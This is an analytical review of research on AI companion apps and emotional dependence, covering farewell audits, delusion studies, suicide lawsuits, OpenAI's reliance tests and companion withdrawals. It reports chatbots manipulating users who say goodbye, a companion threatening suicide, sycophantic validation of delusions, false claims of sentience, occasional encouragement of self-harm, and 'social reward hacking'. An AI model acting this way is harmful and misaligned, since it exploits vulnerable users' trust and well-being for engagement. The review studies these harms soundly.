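The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and it falls to 31% when Flourish is included. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations. The apps' replies were real and came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

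To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who got a hint that the companion had one more thing to say sent about 15 times as many messages, but still stayed for only 98 seconds. Among people who carried on after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

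*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that a companion that appears distressed draws on people's urge to care for others, so that leaving means abandoning someone as well as giving up a source of comfort. The experiment's result for guilt fits this theory poorly, because a plea that the companion existed only for the user kept people for less time than any other tactic. But they had known the companion for only 15 minutes, so this was hardly a fair test of the theory.

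Chen and Hiniker's interviews fit the theory better. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was wrong. Another participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person.

### Do companies encourage attachment on purpose?

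Companion apps have a clear commercial motive to keep users coming back because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on repeat use. Flourish, the one app with no manipulative farewells, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that apps use such farewells to make money, but a single app that differs from the others in several ways can't establish it.

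A company's motive to keep users talking also depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra minute of use. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply, so it wants customers to renew but doesn't necessarily want them to talk longer. Manipulation can also hurt the business. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others.

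The audit and the interviews record what the apps' messages said, but include no internal company documents, training targets or hidden instructions that would show why. Sometimes the cause may be a user. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had created, based on a mentally ill character in a book. The audit also used popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written to be possessive will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company wants. User-created characters can't explain Replika's messages, because the company supplies the companion. But a model that has learned from novels and human conversations could produce "You're leaving already?" without anyone asking for it.

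*Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop where thirteen researchers tried to sort the features that make chatbots emotionally powerful into deliberate choices and by-products. They put instant replies under deliberate choices and RLHF mostly under by-products, but placed maximising engagement close to the line between the two.

A company's intent may matter less than it seems. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to love something "that is always there for you, that never criticises you". A company that understands this appeal and can read its app's goodbye messages is responsible for leaving them in place, even if nobody there wrote them.

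### Telling support from engagement-seeking

Bengio and colleagues mention one research programme on this problem, socioaffective alignment. Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author of the British trial, proposed it with colleagues. AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Much of the research treats those goals as fixed before the conversation starts, but Kirk and colleagues argue that in a long relationship the chatbot helps to shape them. Callum wants comfort after a bad shift in his first week, but by his sixth he wants the app itself. A model that then gives him exactly what he wants is satisfying a desire it helped to create.

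They call the harmful version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well by means its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. A chatbot does this socially if its warmth or flattery leads to longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. Neither the company nor the user has to intend this, which makes it harder to notice than a scam.

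Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas. The first is the conflict between what a person wants now and what will be good for them later. The second is how people can make their own choices when the relationship is changing their preferences. The third is how to weigh the benefits of AI companionship against the need for human company.

All three come up when Callum says he is too tired for the quiz. Urging him to go might help him make friends, or it might pressure him out of a sensible decision to rest. If he had told the app in his first week that he wanted to meet people, encouragement would at least serve his own goal. Otherwise, the developer has to guess what he wants.

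Return visits and ratings don't help much in distinguishing users the app has helped from users who can't put it down, since both groups will return tomorrow and may give it five stars. The chatbot's messages can be ambiguous too, because a good listener would say "Tell me more" and an app would send the same words to prolong a session. A developer could learn more by asking users after a month whether they are glad of the time they spent, or by checking whether they see their friends less. But asking them relies on their insight into their own habits, and checking on their friendships would require the company to monitor their private lives.

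Kirk and colleagues call for long-term studies of real users and for systems that help people recognise patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection, but they don't offer a test that a developer could apply to a particular reply. Goodbyes are the easiest place to start testing replies, because the user has just said they want to leave.

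## Can reliance on a chatbot contribute to delusion or suicide?

A chatbot may worsen delusions in people who are already ill or becoming ill. Hospital records and chat logs from 2026 support this, but they don't show how often it happens or whether the same people would have deteriorated anyway. The evidence on suicide is weaker, and much of it comes from lawsuits that are unresolved or settled.

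Bengio and colleagues wrote that chatbot use may interact with existing mental health problems, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking, and that news outlets had described isolated cases of psychosis or suicide. They found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and noted that systematic studies were lacking. OpenAI's 0.07% figure for possible psychosis or mania doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributes to either, since it includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

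The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats mental illness separately from emotional dependence because illness affects autonomy less directly. Illness can impair people's ability to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values, so a chatbot that worsens the illness also reduces their autonomy. Either problem can occur alone. For example, a woman who panics when her companion app goes down may understand that her companion is software. A man who thinks ChatGPT has helped him invent faster-than-light travel may feel little affection for it.

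Still, dependence could plausibly make a delusion more likely. People who trust a chatbot and need it emotionally may find it harder to notice when they should doubt a reply, and those who have withdrawn from friends have fewer people to correct them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the changes that may come before a crisis. A delusion could also increase dependence, because someone who comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious has a new reason to be loyal to it.

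### The proposed feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that a user and an agreeable chatbot can push each other towards a false belief. (*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.)

Suppose Callum, the invented nurse, starts to wonder whether his colleagues want him sacked. He asks his companion app, which replies that his suspicion makes sense. Now more confident, he tells it about two colleagues whispering in a corridor. Because the conversation already contains his suspicion and the app's agreement, the app is now more likely to agree that there is a plot. He also starts avoiding his colleagues, who could have told him that they were planning his birthday.

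Agreement alone can do a lot of damage here. Say Callum begins by thinking there is a 10% chance of a plot, or odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that the app is twice as likely to agree with him if the plot is real. Each agreeing reply then doubles his odds, and after five of them the odds are:

(1 ÷ 9) × 2⁵ ≈ 3.6

That is a probability of about 78%. But if the app would have agreed whether or not his theory was true, its replies are not evidence, and he should still be at 10%. He did the arithmetic correctly but misjudged the app. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model in which even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can end up in this position. Making chatbots truthful might not be enough to prevent it, since an app could mention only the facts that support his theory.

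Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence that the model adapts to a paranoid user, but poor evidence that people adapt to a paranoid chatbot, because the "user" was also a language model continuing a paranoid text, a limit Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge.

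*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with *folie à deux* is more figurative than accurate. In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop needs only a chatbot that agrees too readily. The paper's more serious objection is that nobody knows what diagnosis most of the people in the reported cases would have received.

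Researchers have since tested more thoroughly how chatbots respond to signs of delusion. In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones (The Washington Times, 2026). Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports that every version responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements too often to be acceptable in a clinic, and that the free version did worst. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still produced the kinds of reply associated with such spirals.

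### What hospital records show

In the largest clinical study, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusion in another 21%. It rarely seemed to trigger new symptoms.

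The 0.013% includes only cases in which a clinician learned about the patient's chatbot use and recorded it, and many of the 215,712 patients may never have used a chatbot. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk of using one.

Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 who had delusions about AI but no sign of having used it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are eager for an explanation of what is happening to them, and a chatbot will always give them one. But first episodes usually happen to young people, who also use chatbots more, so age could explain some of the difference.

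The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, so it would have included about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o was to blame, but it could also reflect that more people took up chatbots and more psychiatrists learned to ask about them over the same period.

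A Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT". According to Futurism, it found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots and 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have worsened. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Some other patients had used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The rate of apparent harm is about five times Vanderbilt's, partly because the Danish team counted more than psychosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the team, had predicted in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. Expectations could have influenced how the team judged harm from short clinical notes, though his prediction isn't a reason to dismiss the findings.

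Individual case reports give more detail, but they also show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. *You're Not Crazy* describes a medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania who came to think that her dead brother might have left behind an AI version of himself. She understood how language models work, which suggests that education is not a reliable safeguard. She had also gone 36 hours without sleep, and severe sleep loss can bring on psychotic symptoms on its own. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, drugs set off the episode.

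Neither study of records compared patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't, so the psychosis may have led to the heavy chatbot use. Psychiatrists at UCSF call this a "chicken and egg" problem and are collecting patients' chat logs to study which came first. The chatbot would look more responsible if a patient's messages became delusional only after weeks of flattering replies than if the first message already described a conspiracy.

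### What chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best look so far at such conversations. It uses chat logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time.

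About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The study also gives the most direct evidence linking attachment to delusion, because all 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. In the three messages after a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to return it and to imply that it was conscious. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others.

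This shows that attachment and delusion occurred together in these 19 people, but not that attachment is dangerous. Many of them came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. If most heavy users are equally affectionate and never become delusional, affection is useless as a warning sign. To find out, researchers would have to label the logs of heavy users who stayed well.

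The logs also contained 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. These percentages are rough, since a few people may have written most of the messages, but a failure rate near one in ten is alarming. Tests that ask single questions can make chatbots look safer, but they can't show how a model behaves after weeks of intimate conversation. In one such test that Bengio and colleagues cite, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the highest-risk questions about suicide and differed mainly on medium-risk ones.

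### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, after using Character.AI. In 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that he died as a result of long and deeply intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties settled. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, so the case didn't establish whether the chatbots contributed to his death. Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, which ordinarily pauses lawsuits against a company and may delay anyone who still has a claim.

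Adam Raine, 16, confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can apply to a defective product even if the company took care. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. OpenAI wrote the same day that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

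Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine case to proceed together with about a dozen others. One of them concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. A judge has also let a separate suit over those deaths continue, according to The Answer San Diego. That decision means only that the claims deserve a hearing.

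By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*), so verdicts may be years away. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

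A court could reasonably find that a chatbot contributed to one person's death, but that wouldn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users died at that rate, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would mean 630 more or fewer deaths, and no collection of news stories or lawsuits could reveal it. Some users have reported that chatbots reduced their suicidal thoughts, and lawsuits don't capture those cases.

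### Why therapy chatbots are different

Bengio and colleagues also report that specialist mental health chatbots can produce small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, and that people particularly benefit from using them at any hour. For the improvements, they cite a feasibility trial of a guided chatbot for young people in Jordan. Feasibility trials mainly test whether a larger trial would be practical, so the size of the benefit is provisional.

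Other studies also suggest that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports possible benefits from two older products, Woebot and Wysa, but calls the evidence preliminary. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far. A waiting list is an easy comparison, but it may be the realistic one for people without a therapist.

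None of these results carry over to companions, because the products do different things. If Callum told a tool based on cognitive behavioural therapy that his colleagues wanted him sacked, it might take him through the evidence for and against the idea and then end the exercise. A companion's conversation has no set end, and a reply that takes his side may keep him talking. "Guided" also usually means that a person supports the user alongside the program, which companion apps don't provide. And a trial that measures depression over a few weeks can miss dependence or delusion. Bengio and colleagues endorse even the specialist tools only for low-risk management of symptoms, and cite tests in which both specialist and general models responded inconsistently to simulated users who mentioned suicide.

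## What have developers changed, and does it work?

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and by the company's own tests its replies improved a good deal in late 2025. But those tests score replies, so they don't measure whether users have become less dependent. Developers have also restricted or withdrawn some companions, and there is decent evidence that sudden changes of this kind distress people who were attached to the companions.

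### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company changed ChatGPT's default model that year. Staff first wrote a detailed guide that distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is narrower than the one Bengio and colleagues use for emotional dependence, but such attachment is easier to spot in a transcript. OpenAI then trained the model to follow its guides. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies.

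In one example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and then asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the reply ends by fishing for a compliment and more conversation. The question could help someone work out what their friendships lack, but the criticism is fair because the question also invites a person who may already talk to AI too much to keep talking.

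OpenAI reported that, in ordinary use, its new model's replies fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often than those of the August version of GPT-5. It also reported that an automated grader passed 97% of the new model's replies on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 50%, and that clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than with the older GPT-4o, in a sample of 507.

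The clinicians' figure is the smallest, although it should be the largest. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the August GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the new model should have beaten GPT-4o by more than it beat the August model. Perhaps the clinicians were harder to satisfy than the automated grader or saw different conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three topics they reviewed, so the standard for a good reply is itself disputed.

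The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the announcement gives no starting rate. A fall from 10% of replies to 2% would matter far more than a fall from 0.1% to 0.02%.

### Later models

Some of the improvement was lost within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant failed 5.5% of the time on the emotional reliance test, compared with 1.4% for the October model. Early measurements also suggested, with low confidence, that it did worse in live use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test but better in live use.

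The two measures can give different results because the test is deliberately close to a worst case. It typically uses a very long conversation in which older models have already replied badly, and scores the new model's next reply.

The test has also changed. The August model scored 50.7% in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October and 68.8% in the November document, presumably because OpenAI had altered the conversations or the grading. Scores are therefore safe to compare only within one document.

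By 2026 OpenAI was using a more realistic test, in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies, the conversation develops in response, and every reply counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Acceptable replies on emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

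The failure rate rose from 1.5% for GPT-5.4 to 8.5% for GPT-5.5, so training one model to handle reliance well evidently doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model. OpenAI's document on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows that the score on a test of emotional reliance fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, and the score on a new test for users under 18 fell from 93.7% to 92.1%. OpenAI considers the two models' scores comparable on both tests and saw no increase in bad replies on emotional reliance in live use. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests.

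These are OpenAI's tests of its own policy, so they can't show whether ChatGPT handles attachment better than Claude, Gemini or Replika. Outside researchers would need to test all four with the same conversations to find that out.

### What a score for replies can't show

A chatbot's failure rate on hard test cases probably overstates how often it gives ordinary users a bad reply. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) found that a mental health chatbot failed far more often on test sets than in 20,000 real conversations. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, the chatbot's vendor, but OpenAI gives the same warning about its own scores.

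A model can also score highly when, as with Callum, the invented nurse, each reply is acceptable but the user sees less and less of their friends. Tests with simulated users can't detect this, because simulated users have no real friendships that could weaken over six months.

OpenAI has begun to carry safety information from one conversation to another, but said this work focused on self-harm and harm to others. Extending it to emotional dependence would make sense because dependence shows mainly in repeated behavior, which information from earlier conversations could in principle help OpenAI notice. However, it would also mean keeping notes on people's emotional lives.

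A better test would measure what happens to users. OpenAI already compares model versions in live use. Suppose it gave a million people the new model and another million the old one for three months. If 0.15% of the old-model group (1,500 people) then showed heightened attachment in a given week, a comparison of this size would usually detect a rate about 10% lower in the new-model group (1,350 people).

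### Break reminders, age checks and bans

ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's October announcement gives no figures on whether people take them or feel better for it. Reminders tied to session length will miss some heavy users. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, most companion users had sessions of half an hour or less. Someone who opens an app for ten minutes, ten times a day, might never see a reminder.

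OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI says these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. That may well produce better replies. But in *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note complaints from users who were cut off mid-conversation from the model they preferred for emotional support.

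For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. It also gives parents some controls. The company tested Astra with its teenage protections switched on, so the scores don't show how often the system misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult and leaves those protections off.

Character.AI went further, first limiting under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and then, in late November 2025, ending open-ended chat for them altogether. Do and colleagues cite later research that found the loss highly distressing for some users. Some of these teenagers may have lied about their age or moved to another app, so researchers would have to follow them beyond Character.AI to find out whether the ban reduced dependence.

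### Replika's sudden change

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without warning. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

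De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, so much of the increase came from people posting more. The share of posts that were negative rose from roughly 25% to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same period of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change is the likely cause.

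It is less clear how much of this was grief. Software sorted the posts by emotion and found sadness most often, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically significant. Some people had lost a feature they were paying for. Upset users may also have been the most likely to post, so the figures can't show how the average user felt.

A separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues helps to distinguish grief from a customer's irritation. It asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika (both about 75). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product, at 64 compared with 47 for a favourite brand. Only a pet scored higher, at 75. The respondents were enthusiasts from Replika's own online communities, and people often predict their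 feelings badly, but the pattern suggests that more than annoyance was involved.

De Freitas and colleagues' explanation is that users felt their original companion had gone, even though the app still worked. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. Users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. A study of the #Keep4o campaign, which Do and colleagues summarise, found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion, and that they also cared about having a choice. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues later studied the GPT-5 launch alongside Replika's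 change, and treats the results as direct evidence that users can experience an update as the loss of a relationship.

There were good reasons to retire GPT-4o. It was known for sycophancy and appeared often in the chat logs involving delusions that Moore and colleagues studied, and OpenAI's clinicians preferred how its successor handled emotional reliance. Some of the people most upset to lose GPT-4o may have been among those it was harming.

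### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases, across 19 platforms, in which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases and commercial pressure in 11. In 20 cases the company gave users inadequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

For 19 of these events, they analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used classifiers to estimate what share of each day's messages expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They then used a statistical model to project the earlier trend forward and compared the projection with the actual shares. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls for wider shifts in mood.

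After an average disruption, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds for stress rose by 5.8%. These are small changes. If 5% of messages had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the data are compatible with no increase.

Some changes removed or heavily restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a favourite model or intimate conversation. After these, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes (plausible range 10% to 91%). Loneliness rose 49% more when the company offered no practical help (range 7% to 108%).

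Those ranges are wide because the study compares kinds of disruption using only 19 events. Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had provoked documented complaints, so their averages probably exaggerate the effect of a routine update. They also measured what communities wrote rather than users' health, so the figures would rise if contented users fell silent while distressed ones posted more, even if nobody's state of mind had changed.

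### Taking a companion away from someone who depends on it

A dependent person would be distressed to lose a companion whether or not it was good for them, so their distress doesn't show that it was good for them or that they will be better off without it. The data from Do and colleagues stop two weeks after each change, and the Replika posts stop at the end of February 2023, so neither study can show how people were doing by the summer.

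Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly when people gave up AI, but those volunteers chose to stop and knew they could go back. Their result is a poor guide to what would happen if Callum's app disappeared overnight, because he would lose his way of coping with bad shifts before he had found another.

Advance warning probably helps. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among the more attached. But in their own data, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. When the companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, many users still described the loss as a death.

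Practical help, such as letting people export their conversations, can also work against reducing dependence. People can use the exports to rebuild a companion elsewhere, as many Soulmate users tried to do. That may ease their loneliness now, but it may also move the dependence to a new app. For someone already dependent, a gradual reduction with a known end date and support from a person seems better than either a sudden cut-off or a perfect copy. This is a judgement, since none of these studies compared a gradual reduction with a sudden one.

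If a companion is encouraging a child to self-harm, the company should stop it the same day and put the child in touch with help. But an urgent danger to some users rarely requires an abrupt change for all of them. The Italian regulator was concerned about children's access to sexual content, so Luka could have blocked minors at once and given adults a few weeks' notice.

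## Why did the authors urge policymakers to take this seriously?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 contains no policy recommendations, on companions or anything else. Yoshua Bengio called for action individually, telling Politico that people can form relationships with ordinary chatbots and that replies that please them now may not be good for them. There is a good case for acting before the evidence is complete, as long as the first rules are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce better evidence. The case for taking companions away from adults is much weaker.

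### Who called for action

The International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence, and the case for political action was Bengio's own. Pieter Haeck's Politico article, *AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn*, came out on the same day as the report, 3 February 2026. It opens by saying that "top scientists" think politicians should take emotional bonds with chatbots seriously, so a reader could easily conclude that the experts had jointly asked for this.

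The contributors would have struggled to agree on what to ask of policymakers. Their writing group included Rishi Bommasani, first author of an article arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and Stephen Casper, who disagrees. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands can delay the rules that would produce the missing evidence, and it criticises Bommasani's article by name. Both men could help to summarise what researchers know about AI, but they would probably have recommended different laws.

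Bengio keeps scientific assessment separate from policy advice. When he presented a separate assessment at the United Nations in July 2026, he told reporters that if a scientific panel recommended policies, its work would become "very politicized" and it would be less able to provide evidence. He is less reserved when he speaks for himself. The headline of Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the February launch, quotes him as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". The risks he raised there included deception and cheating by AI models, so his remarks on companions are part of a broader message that governments should respond once evidence starts to appear.

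It is sensible to keep the report's findings separate from its chair's opinions, but the distinction is easily lost because most people learn about the report from news articles, where the two appear side by side.

### Bengio's reasons

Bengio's best-supported reason is that ordinary chatbots can become companions, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in the Reddit posts they studied. A politician who thinks of companions as a niche product for lonely people will underestimate how many voters could bond with a chatbot.

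Bengio also argued that chatbots try to please people in the moment. Training on human approval does push them to do so, but there is less evidence that this harms people. In the month-long British trial, warmer chatbots had no detectable effect on users' mental health or social lives. His argument therefore gives more reason to worry about how companies train chatbots than to believe that many users have already been harmed.

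His comparison with social media is about timing as well as design. *AI companions*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, develops the same comparison. It argues that governments introduced safeguards for social media only after the harms were widespread, and that they can still set rules for companions before people build their daily lives around them. This is a reasonable lesson about delay, but researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed young people's mental health, and the comparison can't show how dangerous companions are.

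Finally, Bengio pointed out that politicians are worried about the effect on adolescents. European lawmakers had asked for action on AI companions only weeks earlier. This helps explain why the subject was likely to get policymakers' attention, but political concern isn't evidence of harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) suggests that minors' developmental needs may make them more susceptible to emotional harm, but describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited. It also found documented harms among adults, whom a law about adolescents would not protect.

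### One law for all chatbots, or rules for companions?

Bengio told Politico he would prefer horizontal legislation, which covers many AI risks or products at once, to rules written only for companions. This follows from his point about ordinary chatbots. A law on products "designed to engage emotionally" would cover Replika but arguably not ChatGPT. Yet among British adults who used AI for company or emotional support, far more used general-purpose systems than dedicated companions. A company might also avoid such a law by dropping the word "companion" from its advertising.

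The Virginia Division of Legislative Services report similarly concludes that the distinction between companions and other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy. The documented emotional harms generally involved people who had turned to a chatbot for intimacy, romance or mental health support. Only some of the chatbots were sold for those purposes.

But a law broad enough to cover cyberattacks, deepfakes and loneliness may do little about loneliness. If it required developers to assess and reduce "serious risks", for example, a company could comply by testing whether its model helps people make weapons, without ever checking whether its users see their friends less.

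Some rules that cover AI in general would also miss small companion companies. Bengio and colleagues note that some current approaches use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which developers must manage risks. That makes sense for risks that grow with a model's abilities. But a start-up that adds a persona and memory to another company's model does little training, so it could fall below the threshold even if its app is more manipulative than any large developer's product.

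Lawmakers could instead write a narrow rule about conduct and apply it to every chatbot. For example, they could forbid chatbots from responding to a goodbye by claiming they will suffer if the user leaves. The rule would cover ChatGPT as well as Replika, and a bank's customer-service bot wouldn't have to change. This would have the breadth Bengio wants without being vague, and it looks better than either a companion-only law or a general duty on its own.

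Bengio also called for more AI expertise in government. Bengio and colleagues observe that some institutions struggle to build technical capacity, and that major laws typically take years while the best AI systems improve from month to month. With AI companions, officials would need that expertise for ordinary tasks, such as noticing when a company announces a large improvement without giving the starting rate. Governments will also need psychologists, because a specialist in language models may not know how to tell a comforting habit from a harmful one.

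### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when a technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but people may suffer while they wait for conclusive data.

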